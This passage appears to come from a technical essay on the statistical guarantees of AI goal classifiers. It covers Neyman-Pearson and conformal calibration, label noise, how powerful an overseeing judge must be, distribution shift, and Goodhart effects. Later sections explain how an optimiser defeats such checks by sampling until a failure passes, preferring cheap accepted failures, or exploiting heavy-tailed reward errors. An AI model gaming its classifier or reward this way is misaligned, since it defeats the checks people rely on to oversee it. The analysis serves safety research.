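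Researchers have since proved more by making stronger assumptions about the data. In *Neyman-Pearson classification*, Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) assume that both classes follow bell curves in many dimensions, with the same spread but different centres. They were motivated by a lung cancer data set with 31 patients in the rarer class, about half as many as the umbrella algorithm would need for calibration alone. Under the bell-curve assumption, the threshold can be calculated from estimated means and spreads, with no minimum sample size. They also prove that the miss rate of one of their classifiers, which still uses the umbrella threshold, approaches the lowest possible rate as the data grow.

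Wang and colleagues' classifier makes the same assumption but avoids splitting the data. They simulated 50 examples of each class with α = 5% and δ = 10%. The umbrella algorithm had to hold out 45 of the 50 failures, which left five for training, and it missed 61% of successes on average. The new classifier trained on all the data and missed 45%, with an average false-positive rate of 3.1%. An earlier method that also assumes bell curves but splits the data missed 76%. With perfect knowledge of the distributions, the miss rate would be 33%. The new classifier also controlled false positives better than its competitors on spam emails, whose features are far from following a bell curve.

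This trade is risky for a goal classifier. The bell-curve methods work with few failures because they use an assumed shape in place of the missing data, mainly in the tail, where the threshold lies. If the scores of real failures have a heavier tail than a bell curve, the true false-positive rate can exceed α however carefully the designer estimates the means and spreads. One good result on spam is weak evidence that the methods would control the rate for a burrito classifier.

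Other variants keep the umbrella algorithm's counting argument but change other parts of the method. Liu and colleagues apply it to molecules represented as multi-dimensional arrays of numbers, for tasks such as screening for compounds that cause cancer. Without calibration, state-of-the-art neural networks could exceed the desired cap on the false-positive rate in 70–90% of repeated experiments, even when their overall accuracy was high.

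*HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides software for classes ranked by importance, such as severe, mild and no disease. The algorithm sets a threshold for the most serious class first, then sets each later threshold based on the earlier ones, with a separate error cap for each class. A designer could use it to treat poisonous burritos more strictly than stale ones, which a single false-positive rate cannot do. But capping the error rate for poisonous burritos at 1% would require 299 held-out poisonous burritos. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) lets the classifier abstain and controls both kinds of error among the cases it does decide.

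### Tolerance limits and conformal prediction

The umbrella algorithm's threshold is a one-sided tolerance limit for the scores of class 0. This is an older idea from statistics, a value that, with a stated confidence, lies above at least a stated share of a population.

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to attach error guarantees to any model's output, also relies on ranks. A simple version gives each new outcome a p-value:

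p = (1 + number of held-out failures that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

It accepts the outcome if p is at most α. With 19 held-out failures and α = 5%, an outcome must outscore all 19, which a new failure does with probability 1/20. This method therefore seems to achieve with 19 failures what the umbrella algorithm needs 59 to achieve.

The conformal guarantee of 5% is an average over many possible sets of calibration data, but a designer has only one set. The probability that a set of 19 failures gives a true false-positive rate above 5% is 0.95^19, or 38%. With 59 failures, the conformal rule lets two of them score above the threshold, and the true rate exceeds 5% in 43% of draws. An average may be enough for a company that recalibrates its classifier every day, but the umbrella algorithm's guarantee is more useful to a designer who calibrates once and then has a system build thousands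 of things.

Conformal methods make a slightly weaker assumption about the data than the umbrella algorithm does. They assume that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Neither method's assumption allows for new cases of a different kind. Hu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *CoFact* that real uses of language models often violate exchangeability.

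### Certifying the output of language models

These methods suit language models because the goal "give a true answer" is hard to define by rule, but people can label answers as right or wrong. In *FactTest* (2025, first released in 2024), Nie, Hou and colleagues treat wrong answers as class 0 and cap the probability of certifying one as truthful. The model abstains from questions that fail the test. *FactTest* reports an accuracy improvement of more than 40% on question-answering benchmarks. Since the gain comes from abstaining, this figure does not show how many correct answers the test withheld.

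*FactTest* also states that its method works with any number of labelled examples. This is compatible with the minimum sample size only in a limited sense, because below that minimum a rank-based threshold can keep its guarantee on the false-positive rate only by certifying nothing.

*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) controls the share of bad outputs among those it selects, rather than the false-positive rate. The difference matters when most candidates are bad. Suppose 990 of 1,000 burritos are bad and a classifier has a false-positive rate of 5%. It accepts about 50 bad burritos and at most 10 good ones, so at least 83% of what it accepts is bad, even though it meets its cap on false positives. A cap on the share of bad selections prevents this, at least on average.

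*Conformal Alignment* starts with outputs that people have compared with a reference, such as X-ray reports compared with a radiologist's own. It uses part of these data to train a model that predicts how well an output will match its reference. It uses the rest as calibration data to compute a p-value, similar to the one above, for each new output. The method then selects the k candidates with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which the kth-smallest of all m p-values is at most αk/m. With 500 candidates and α = 5%, for example, it can select exactly ten only if the tenth-smallest p-value is at most 0.1%. A p-value that small requires at least 999 calibration examples.

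Gui and colleagues tested the method on answers from two language models, OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, and found that fairly light training was enough to identify trustworthy outputs. However, they labelled the answers crudely, counting an answer as good if its wording overlapped enough with a reference answer. The guarantee applies to that label, so a false answer that shares enough words with the true one counts as a success.

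Another approach changes the output instead of accepting or rejecting it. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) make the model's claims less specific until the method can guarantee that they are correct. The answer may then be too vague to use.

Later work extends the guarantees in several directions, and a designer who borrows one has to check which error it limits. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025), by Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, combines several detection scores and calibrates them on prompts that did not lead to hallucinations. With a large enough calibration set, the method wrongly flags at most a share α of sound answers, with probability 1 − δ. This guarantee has the same form as the umbrella algorithm's, but with the classes swapped, so α limits how often the detector rejects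 good answers and not how often it accepts bad ones. For a goal classifier, the same guarantee would limit how often it misses fulfilled goals.

A false-positive rate gives a stale burrito the same weight as a poisonous one. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* instead controls measures of loss that can give extra weight to the worst outputs. It calibrates a machine's scores against human ratings, so the guarantee concerns harm as people judge it. *Conf-Gen* adapts related methods to generative models more broadly, including image generators, and relaxes some of their theoretical assumptions.

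The umbrella algorithm's α limits only the average false-positive rate over P0, so the rate can be much higher for some kinds of failure. If one kitchen makes a fifth of all bad burritos, the classifier can accept 25% of that kitchen's failures and none of anyone else's, and still have a false-positive rate of 5%. Ye, Pan and Li observe in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* that one global threshold can likewise give too little protection on hard prompts and too much on easy ones, and they make the threshold depend on the prompt's features.

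## What the negative examples and their labels leave out

A cap on the average false-positive rate gives the least protection against rare kinds of failure. Suppose that 2% of bad burritos contain a poison nobody thought of. These burritos look and smell excellent, and the classifier accepts every one. It accepts 3% of the other bad burritos. Its false-positive rate is 0.02 × 100% + 0.98 × 3% = 4.94%, so it meets a cap of 5%.

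This can happen even when nothing is wrong with the data. Suppose the poisoned burritos in the calibration data are correctly labelled as failures, because the people who ate them fell ill. With 1,000 held-out failures and α = δ = 5%, the umbrella algorithm lets 38 of them score above the threshold. About 20 of the 1,000 contain the poison, and if those have the highest scores, they all end up above the threshold, along with about 18 other failures.

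With a smaller sample, the classifier would have been more likely to reject the poisoned burritos. With 59 held-out failures, none may score above the threshold, so a single poisoned burrito among them would raise the threshold to its own score. There is a 70% chance that the sample contains at least one. The larger sample lets the algorithm use more of its 5% allowance for false positives, and poisoned burritos are rare enough to be accepted within that allowance.

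A type of failure that makes up a share s of class 0 can have a false-positive rate as high as α/s, or 100% if s is no larger than α. A designer can therefore hold every type that makes up at least 2% of failures to a rate of at most 5% by capping the overall rate at 0.1%. But this takes 2,995 held-out failures, and the stricter threshold makes the classifier miss many more successes. Applying the same 5% limit to types as rare as one failure in 10,000 would require an overall cap of five in a million, which takes about 600,000 held-out failures.

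### Why no method can promise the rate at every input

In conformal prediction, a marginal guarantee holds on average over all inputs, while a conditional guarantee holds at each input separately. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose predictions about a drug are right 95% of the time but always wrong for patients under 25.

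For a goal classifier, a conditional guarantee would mean that, for every possible failure, the chance of accepting it is at most α, where the chance is over the draw of the data used to build the classifier. This would rule out the poison example. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that no useful method can provide such a guarantee without assumptions about the distribution.

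Suppose a method accepts a particular good burrito more than 5% of the time. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that burritos almost exactly like this one are bad. If they make up one in a billion of all burritos, a sample of a thousand has only a one-in-a-million chance of including any. The method therefore receives practically the same data in both worlds and accepts the burrito about equally often, which breaks the guarantee in the second world because the burrito is bad there.

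Because the method cannot determine which world it is in, it can accept almost any given burrito at most 5% of the time, however good the burrito is. It therefore misses at least 95% of successes, and accepting 5% of burritos at random does just as well. The result does not apply to inputs that recur exactly, because a method can look up how earlier copies turned out. This exception does not help with burritos, since no two are exactly alike.

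One way around this is to assume that similar outcomes nearly always have the same label. A method can then estimate the error rate around each input from its neighbours, and the estimates improve as the data grow. The assumption is reasonable for many medical measurements but much less so for poison, since a trace of toxin can make a good burrito deadly while changing almost nothing else about it.

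Barber and colleagues considered a weaker guarantee that must hold only for groups above a minimum size, such as every group that contains at least 10% of patients. They proved that, for predictions of a numerical quantity, no method can do much better than the trivial solution of tightening the overall error rate, here from 5% to 0.5%. The guarantee is hard to meet because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of unrelated patients, which no one would think to check.

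When categories are fixed in advance, Vovk's method provides a guarantee for each one by comparing each new case only with calibration examples in the same category. The Neyman-Pearson cap is one such guarantee, with the true label as the category. A designer who knows of several types of failure can calibrate on each type separately and use the highest resulting threshold. At α = δ = 5%, this requires at least 59 held-out failures of each type.

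There can even be infinitely many groups if their shapes are simple enough. Barber and colleagues consider all groups of patients within some distance of a central point, which is a natural way to define "patients like this one". Their method works well if there are far more calibration examples than features. But if there are more than twice as many features as examples, and the data are assumed only to be exchangeable, no method beats the trivial solution. For a 3D scan with a million measurements, this limit applies until there are about half a million examples.

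*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists further ways to get around part of the impossibility result, including a requirement that errors balance out under a weighting of the inputs. These help a designer who knows which groups or weightings matter, but they offer little protection from a poison nobody has thought of.

### How many of the accepted outcomes are good

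Even if the false-positive rate were 5% for every type of failure, most of what the classifier accepts could still be bad, as it was when 990 of 1,000 burritos were bad. The share of accepted items that are bad also depends on how often the classifier rejects good ones. Colquhoun (2014) calculates this share in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* for a screening test for mild cognitive impairment, which about 1% of the population has. The test detects 80% of people who have the condition and wrongly flags 5% of those who do not.

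A classifier with the same rates, given 100 good burritos and 9,900 bad ones, accepts 80 of the good ones and 495 of the bad ones. Only 80 of the 575 accepted burritos, or about 14%, are good.

It is easier to see what drives this in terms of odds:

odds that an accepted outcome is good = (odds before classification) × (1 − miss rate) / (false-positive rate)

Here the classifier multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 80/5 = 16, which raises them from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99, so most accepted candidates are still bad. If 10% of candidates were good, 36% of the accepted ones would be bad, and if half were good, only about 6% would be. The classifier is the same in all three cases. Only the process that makes the candidates differs, and the Neyman-Pearson guarantee includes no assumptions about that process.

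A designer might respond by lowering α until 95% of accepted outcomes are good. If 1% of candidates are good, acceptance must then multiply the odds that an outcome is good by 1,881. In the earlier example, where failures follow N(0,1) and successes follow N(2,1), this requires raising the threshold to about 4.5. The false-positive rate is then about three in a million, and the classifier misses 99.4% of successes. Certifying that rate would take nearly a million held-out failures. It would usually be more practical to improve the source of the candidates so that more of them are good.

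The two problems also compound. Suppose 2% of the 9,900 bad burritos contain the poison from the first example. The classifier accepts all 198 of these, along with 291 other bad burritos and 80 good ones. Poisoned burritos are 2% of the candidates but 35% of what the system would serve, and the classifier still satisfies its false-positive cap.

### Random and systematic labelling errors

So far we have assumed that the labels are correct. But people make mistakes, and the umbrella algorithm can only count failures that somebody has labelled as failures. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, cite an estimate that about 5% of labels in real databases are wrong. They study how such mistakes affect the guarantee, and their results are surprisingly reassuring for one kind of error.

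Let m0 be the share of true failures among the examples labelled "failure", and m1 the share of true failures among those labelled "success". With perfect labels, m0 is 1 and m1 is 0. Yao and colleagues assume that the mislabelled examples are typical of their true class, so the outcomes labelled "failure" follow a mixture of the two true distributions:

m0 × P0 + (1 − m0) × P1

The outcomes labelled "success" follow a similar mixture, with m1 in place of m0. The model also requires m0 to be larger than m1, so the labels are at least somewhat informative.

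Under this model, a designer who ignores the label errors gets a classifier that is too strict. Some of the labelled failures in the calibration data are really successes, which tend to have high scores and so push the threshold up. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with failure scores distributed as N(0,1), success scores as N(2,1), and an m0 of 85%. The threshold that 5% of the labelled failures exceed is 2.52, instead of 1.645 with perfect labels. Only 0.6% of true failures exceed 2.52, but the classifier misses 70% of successes instead of 36%.

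Their algorithm estimates how much of the measured false-positive rate comes from mislabelled successes and subtracts it. Write G0(c) and G1(c) for the shares of labelled failures and labelled successes that score at or below c. The amount to subtract is:

D(c) = (1 − m0)/(m0 − m1) × (G0(c) − G1(c))

This follows from the mixture model. The measured rate exceeds the true one by (1 − m0) times the gap between the true classes' score distributions at c, and mislabelling multiplies that gap by (m0 − m1). Everything in the formula except m0 and m1 can therefore be calculated from the mislabelled data. In the example, with an m1 of 15%, about 13.8% of labelled failures score above 1.645. Subtracting D, which is 8.8 percentage points there, gives the correct rate of 5%.

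To apply the formula, the algorithm splits the labelled failures into three parts: one to train the model, one to supply possible thresholds and one to estimate D. It splits the labelled successes into two parts, one for training and one for estimating D. It then picks the lowest threshold at which the usual upper bound, minus the estimate of D, is at most α. The guarantee is slightly weaker than the original, because the probability that the false-positive rate exceeds α is at most δ plus several terms that shrink as the samples grow. The proof also needs further technical conditions on the scores.

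Yao and colleagues tested the method on 4,601 emails, with genuine emails as class 0 and spam as class 1. They flipped labels at random so that m0 was 95% and m1 was 5%, and set α and δ to 10%. Across four classification methods, the original algorithm almost never exceeded the cap, but it missed 15% to 31% of spam. The adjusted version exceeded the cap in 8% to 10% of 1,000 runs, within the 10% limit set by δ, and missed 12% to 23% of spam.

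The designer has to supply m0 and m1, and overestimating the noise is dangerous. In one simulation the true values were 95% and 5%, but Yao and colleagues gave the algorithm 93% and 7%. With 200 labelled examples of each class, it exceeded the cap in 13.6% of runs, against a target of 10%. With 2,000 of each, it exceeded the cap in 46.2% of runs, because a larger sample leaves a smaller safety margin to absorb the error. Estimates that are right on average aren't good enough, because about half of them will be too high on noise. A cautious designer should assume less noise than there probably is, or use the original algorithm and accept the extra misses.

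Failures mislabelled as "success" also don't bias the threshold if the errors are random. They only leave fewer failures for calibration.

This reassurance doesn't hold when the labeller systematically mistakes some failures for successes. Suppose the labeller judges burritos by taste and appearance, and 10% of bad burritos contain a slow, tasteless poison. The labeller calls all of these good, so none of them enter the class 0 sample, and the threshold is set using only failures that the labeller can detect. If the classifier accepts 5% of the detectable failures and all of the poisoned burritos, its true false-positive rate is 14.5%, but the certified rate is still 5%. The mislabelled burritos also enter the training data as successes, which teaches the model to give similar burritos high scores.

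More data from the same labeller would not reveal the problem, because every new poisoned burrito would get the same wrong label. The correction would not help either, because when all the labelled failures really are failures, m0 is 1 and D is zero, whatever the value of m1. Yao and colleagues do not claim to handle this case, and their model excludes it by assuming that mislabelled failures are typical failures. For a goal classifier, though, it is the more worrying case, because the failures that look most like successes are most likely to get past both the labeller and the model.

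### How powerful the judge must be

Whether systematic errors can be avoided depends on who or what supplies the labels. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about this in March 2016, in the comments on the burrito problem. Christiano (2016) first distinguished two cases. In the first, designers hope that an AI will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended. In the second, a burrito is by definition whatever some judge would identify as one given enough time, where the judge is a process that people can run. Designers then need to hope only that the AI makes no mistakes about the judge's verdict.

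Christiano felt "hopeless" about the first case but optimistic about the second. If the concept "definitely a burrito" is easy to learn, a system rewarded for satisfying the judge will learn it anyway, because making definite burritos is a good way to earn that reward. Designers would not have to build in conservatism separately.

This puzzled Yudkowsky, because generalising cautiously from a few sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal judge, which might have to know about every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming a tamper-proof machine that could not be fooled by poisons its builders didn't know about. Systematic labelling errors are a problem here too, because if the judge cannot detect a poison however long it takes, Christiano's definition counts the poisoned burrito as a success.

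Christiano replied that the main question was how powerful the judge had to be, and agreed that an extremely powerful one would be hard to build. The prospects are much better if the judge only has to be modestly more powerful than the system that makes the burritos, because it does not have to check every burrito. Checking 1% of them would let it spend perhaps 50 times as much on each check as the producer spends on each burrito. For 10,000 burritos, that means 100 checks, which together cost as much as making 5,000 burritos and raise the cost of production by half.

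Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes how such rare checks could guide a system's other decisions. Each time the system is about to act, it consults a person with a very small probability, and otherwise does what it predicts the person would have said. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* adds that this has a statistical advantage, because if people label a random subset of the cases a system encounters in use, the training data resemble those cases. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* also supports Christiano's emphasis on resources, arguing that people could judge most of an AI's actions correctly given enough time, so the main problem is how much time each check takes.

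Rare checks are much weaker as inspection. If ten of the 10,000 burritos contain poison, a random 1% check misses all ten about 90% of the time, so the checks have to work mainly by influencing what the producer learns to make. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes strengthening this effect by making the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, so that a bad action with a 1% chance of being caught is penalised 100 times as heavily as one certain to be caught. But if the judge cannot recognise a poison at all, the chance of detection is zero and no penalty is large enough.

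Fifty times the resources therefore reduce the judge's errors from haste, but may not reduce those from ignorance. A producer can know things about its own work that are very hard to discover from outside. For instance, someone who copies an obscure painting knows where it came from, while a judge may have to search through every painting ever made to check whether it is original. The Arbital entry *informed oversight* considers letting the judge see the producer's reasoning as well as its output. This would remove the producer's advantage, but the judge would have to understand how the producer thinks.

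Christiano thought that a modestly stronger judge would probably be enough but was "certainly not sure". He accepted that one could not simply ask the judge to evaluate the burrito, and he called finding a strategy that lets the judge win "the biggest open problem for my current approach". Yudkowsky's doubt about unknown poisons therefore stands. Yudkowsky's alternative of staying close to a few good examples also relies on someone to confirm that those examples are good, but checking five burritos very thoroughly is far easier than building a judge for all possible burritos.

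A designer can use Christiano's arithmetic to check labels without settling the dispute. Suppose a laboratory tests 299 burritos, drawn at random from those the ordinary labeller called good, and finds no poison. If 1% or more of the burritos labelled good contained a poison the laboratory can detect, the chance of this result would be less than 5%. The result is therefore good evidence that the labeller rarely misses those poisons, but it is no evidence about poisons the laboratory cannot detect.

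## How search raises the false-positive rate

Even when every label is correct and the calibration data include every type of failure, the cap on false positives applies only to failures drawn from the calibration distribution, P0. With probability 1 − δ, the umbrella algorithm produces an accepted region A that contains at most a share α of those failures. An optimiser's failures come from another distribution, Q, so the false-positive rate in use is Q(A).

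In the earlier example, the classifier accepts everything from the North and East kitchens, which make 1% and 4% of the bad burritos, so P0(A) is 5%. If a system doubles the share of its bad burritos that come from those two kitchens, Q(A) is 10%. If all its bad burritos come from North, Q(A) is 100%, even though the classifier is unchanged.

### Four bounds on the new rate

How high Q(A) can go depends on how far Q has moved from P0. The simplest measure of this distance is the density ratio q(x)/p0(x), where q is the density of Q. If the ratio never exceeds M, every part of A is at most M times as probable under Q as under P0, so:

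Q(A) ≤ M × P0(A) ≤ Mα

When the system doubles the share from North and East, M is 2 and the false-positive rate equals the bound of 10%. When it gets everything from North, M is 100 and the bound is 500%. The ratio bound rules out nothing once M reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. The bound is attractive because halving α halves it, but M is infinite if the optimiser ever proposes a kind of failure that P0 never produces.

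Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that Q and P0 give to any single region. Since A is one such region:

Q(A) ≤ α + TV

This bound holds even for new kinds of failure, and it is informative until TV reaches 1 − α. But reducing α can't bring the bound below TV, and this limit reflects a real danger. Suppose an optimiser imitates P0 nine times out of ten and otherwise proposes a failure that the classifier is sure to accept. TV is then at most 10%, but the false-positive rate is above 10% however small α is.

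*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) proves an inequality that includes both of these bounds as special cases. For any γ, Q(A) is at most γα plus the maximum of Q(E) − γP0(E) over all regions E. Setting γ to M gives the ratio bound, and setting it to 1 gives the total-variation bound. Values in between help when only a few outcomes have large ratios. If the ratio is at most 2 except on outcomes that make up 1% of Q, then γ = 2 and α = 5% give a bound of 11%, even if M is infinite.

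The χ² divergence is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1, where the average is over P0. To get a bound from it, define a variable that equals 1 inside A and 0 outside. Under P0, the covariance between this variable and the density ratio is exactly Q(A) − P0(A). A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which are √(P0(A)(1 − P0(A))) and √χ². For any α up to one half, therefore:

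Q(A) ≤ α + √(χ² × α(1 − α))

This bound is uninformative once χ² reaches (1 − α)/α, which is 19 when α is 5%. Dividing α by 100 divides the second term by only about 10.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over Q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, give a short proof of the bound. Write a for P0(A) and b for Q(A). Someone who records only whether the classifier accepts each outcome discards information, which cannot make the two distributions easier to tell apart. Therefore:

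b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)) ≤ KL

On the left, b log b + (1 − b) log(1 − b) is never below −log 2, and −(1 − b) log(1 − a) is never negative. Hence b log(1/a) − log 2 ≤ KL, which gives:

Q(A) ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/α)

This bound is uninformative once KL reaches log(1/(2α)), which is 2.3 nats for an α of 5% and 8.5 nats for an α of 0.01%. With an α of 5%, it is never below 23%, even if Q and P0 are identical. For small divergences, a better bound comes from combining the total-variation bound with the inequality KL ≥ 2TV², listed in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019). This gives Q(A) ≤ α + √(KL/2), which is the smaller bound when α is 5% and KL is below about 0.09.

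The KL bound depends on the logarithm of α, which should worry a designer because halving the bound means squaring α. An optimiser can raise a false-positive rate a thousandfold, from 0.01% to 10%, with a KL divergence of only 0.6 nats, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof.

For comparison, suppose that the scores of failures in the calibration data follow N(0,1), the classifier accepts every score above 1.645, and the scores of the optimiser's failures follow the same distribution shifted upwards.

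| Shift, in standard deviations | Actual Q(A) | Total-variation bound | χ² bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 25% | 17% | 27% |
| 1 | 26% | 43% | 34% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 73% | empty | 90% |
| 3 | 91% | 92% | empty | empty |

A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the false-positive rate by five. The ratio bound doesn't limit the false-positive rate for a shift of any size, because the density ratio grows indefinitely in the upper tail.

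To use any of these bounds, a designer needs an upper limit on the distance. Language models assign a probability to each output, so a designer can estimate a model's KL divergence from an earlier version by averaging over samples. This divergence is measured over all outputs, not just failures, but the same proof works for the event "bad and accepted". If the calibration failures came from the earlier version, that event had a probability of at most α under that version, so the formula limits how often the new version produces an accepted failure. M and χ² are harder to estimate because they depend on outcomes that samples seldom contain. A designer can instead fix M in advance, as quantilizers do by sampling at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution.

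### Sampling until something passes

An optimiser can make all four bounds uninformative without proposing anything unusual. Suppose it draws failures from P0 and submits the first one that the classifier accepts. Every failure it submits is then a false positive, so no valid upper bound on its false-positive rate can be below 100%. If P0(A) equals α, the density ratio is 1/α inside A and zero outside, so TV is 1 − α, χ² is (1 − α)/α and KL is log(1/α). The ratio, total-variation and χ² bounds all equal 100%, and the KL bound is higher.

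The chance that the classifier accepts at least one of N independent failures is:

1 − (1 − α)^N

If the false-positive rate α is 5%, the probability of at least one false positive among N independent draws of negative cases reaches 95% at N = 59. If α is 0.01%, reaching 95% takes about 30,000 draws, which is not many for a computer program.

Fifty-nine is also the size of the smallest calibration set that can certify a cap of 5% with 95% confidence, and both numbers come from the formula log δ / log(1 − α). A calibration set has to be large enough that at least one held-out failure would probably pass if the true rate were α. Otherwise, seeing none pass is only weak evidence that the rate is below α. The searcher repeats the same experiment with new failures. So if the true rate is at the cap, a searcher with as many draws as the smallest adequate calibration set has a 95% chance of finding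 a false positive.

The designer's odds are better than this suggests, because a threshold set with only 59 failures is usually stricter than necessary. If the searcher also draws 59 failures, the highest score among all 118 is equally likely to come from either group, so the searcher succeeds half the time, averaged over calibration draws. With N draws against n calibration failures, the searcher's chance is N/(N + n). Reaching 95% takes 19 times as many draws as there are calibration failures, which is 1,121 draws here. But somebody must label every calibration failure, while the searcher's draws need no labels.

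When some of the candidates are successes, a longer search makes it more likely that the classifier will accept something, but it does not change the odds that the first accepted candidate is a success. Those odds depend on the proportion of successes among the candidates and on the classifier's false-positive and false-negative rates.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (Clarke and Stellato, 2026) addresses the repeated-testing problem in solvers used for planning and scheduling. These solvers often find the best solution early, then spend most of their time proving that it is the best. Clarke and Stellato train a neural network to estimate how far the current solution is from the best, and stop the solver when the estimate falls below a threshold. A run can involve hundreds of these checks, and any of them might stop it too soon. They therefore calibrate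 a single threshold on complete runs, so that the guarantee covers the first time the estimate falls below it. This cut solving time by over 60%. For new problems from the same distribution, the solution has a 95% probability of being within 0.1% of the best.

A designer could calibrate a goal classifier similarly, by running the search 59 times and setting the threshold at the highest score any failure receives. With 95% confidence, at most 5% of future runs would then contain an accepted failure. If each run draws 1,000 failures from N(0,1), this 5% cap means accepting about one failure in 20,000. The threshold for that rate is about 3.9, which rejects 97% of successes from N(2,1). The guarantee also doesn't extend to longer runs. If a run is ten times as long, the chance that it contains an accepted failure can rise from 5% to 40%.

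### The highest score and the lowest cost

The outcome also depends on how the optimiser chooses among candidates that pass. Suppose 100 of a million candidates are real successes, and scores are distributed as N(0,1) for failures and N(2,1) for successes. At a threshold of 1.645, about 50,000 failures and 64 successes pass, so a passing candidate picked at random has about a 1 in 800 chance of being a real success. The candidate with the highest score has about a 1 in 5 chance. Maximising the score helps in this example because the ratio of the success density to the failure density rises with the score.

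An optimiser that picks the cheapest accepted candidate does much worse, even with a far better classifier. Suppose α is 0.01% and the classifier misses no successes, so it accepts all 100 successes and about 100 failures. If cost were unrelated to quality, the cheapest accepted candidate would be a success about half the time. But suppose every failure is cheaper than any success, because a proper burrito takes decent ingredients and a cook's time. The optimiser then picks a failure unless the classifier rejects all 999,900 failures, which has a probability of about 10^−44.

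Cutting α from 5% to 0.01% removes 99.8% of the false positives but has almost no effect on what this optimiser chooses. At an α of one in a million, there is still a 63% chance that at least one failure passes. Reducing that chance to 5% takes an α of about one in 20 million, and certifying that α requires 58 million calibration failures.

The optimiser may try to save money, time, energy or anything else. Taylor and colleagues feared microscopic screwdrivers for this reason. A designer can avoid the problem by rewarding only the classifier's score, but the system is then safe only if the highest-scoring outcomes are good.

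### When a higher score stops meaning a better outcome

Goodhart's law is the maxim from economics that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies it in a simple model where the score is true quality plus an error. Some errors are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a score that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks outcomes perfectly. The damage depends mostly on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

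Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent of it. The table shows the average quality of the top-scoring outcomes when the error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, or a power law in which the chance of an error above x is (0.1/x)^2.5 for x above 0.1.

| Outcomes selected by score | Bell-curve error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
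|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 6.5% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Top 0.14% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 110,000 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

An outcome with a quality of 1 needs an error above 10 to score above 11, while an outcome with a quality of 0 needs an error above 11. Under the power law, these errors are almost equally rare, so good outcomes have hardly any advantage. Under the exponential distribution, the smaller error is more likely by a factor that stays the same however high the score. Under the bell curve, that factor grows with the score, so more selection keeps helping.

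El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that, among the highest scores, the correlation between score and quality is zero for exponential errors and negative for power-law errors. Their results suggest that when errors are heavy-tailed, selecting fewer than the top 14% of outcomes can be counterproductive, even if the overall correlation is 0.99.

For a goal classifier, this means a stricter threshold can be less safe. Suppose an outcome is good if its quality exceeds 0.5, and the classifier has the power-law error from the table. A threshold that accepts the top 6.5% of outcomes has a false-positive rate of 0.54%, and 4% of what it accepts is bad. A threshold that accepts one outcome in 110,000 has a false-positive rate of about one in 120,000, but 47% of what it accepts is bad. The stricter threshold meets a false-positive cap about 650 times lower, but it rejects good outcomes almost as often as bad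 ones. Given enough data, the umbrella algorithm would certify either threshold.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of accepted outcomes returns to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is instead lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

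Their main result concerns language models trained, as is common, to earn a high reward with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. If the reward's errors have heavy tails, such a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward, with almost no divergence and no gain in quality, by very rarely producing an output with an enormous reward. A system that earns the same reward for every accepted outcome cannot exploit this, because no single outcome earns a large reward. But it has no reason to choose an accepted outcome with a higher score over one that takes fewer resources.

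Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two fairly small reward models, and most of their tests suggested light tails, which is mildly reassuring. But they doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, and dependence can change the results a great deal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that dependence does little harm if quality and error together follow a bell curve and quality varies more than error. The correlation between score and quality still fades at the highest scores, but average quality keeps rising, so they call this case benign. Another of their examples shows that a lighter tail is not always safer. In it, large errors tend to occur where quality is low, and average quality falls to its minimum as the score rises, faster when the error's tail is lighter.

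El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an even worse case. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest for the worst outcomes. As selection becomes stricter, the average quality of the selected outcomes falls without limit. A poison that occasionally made a burrito look extremely good would have a similar effect.

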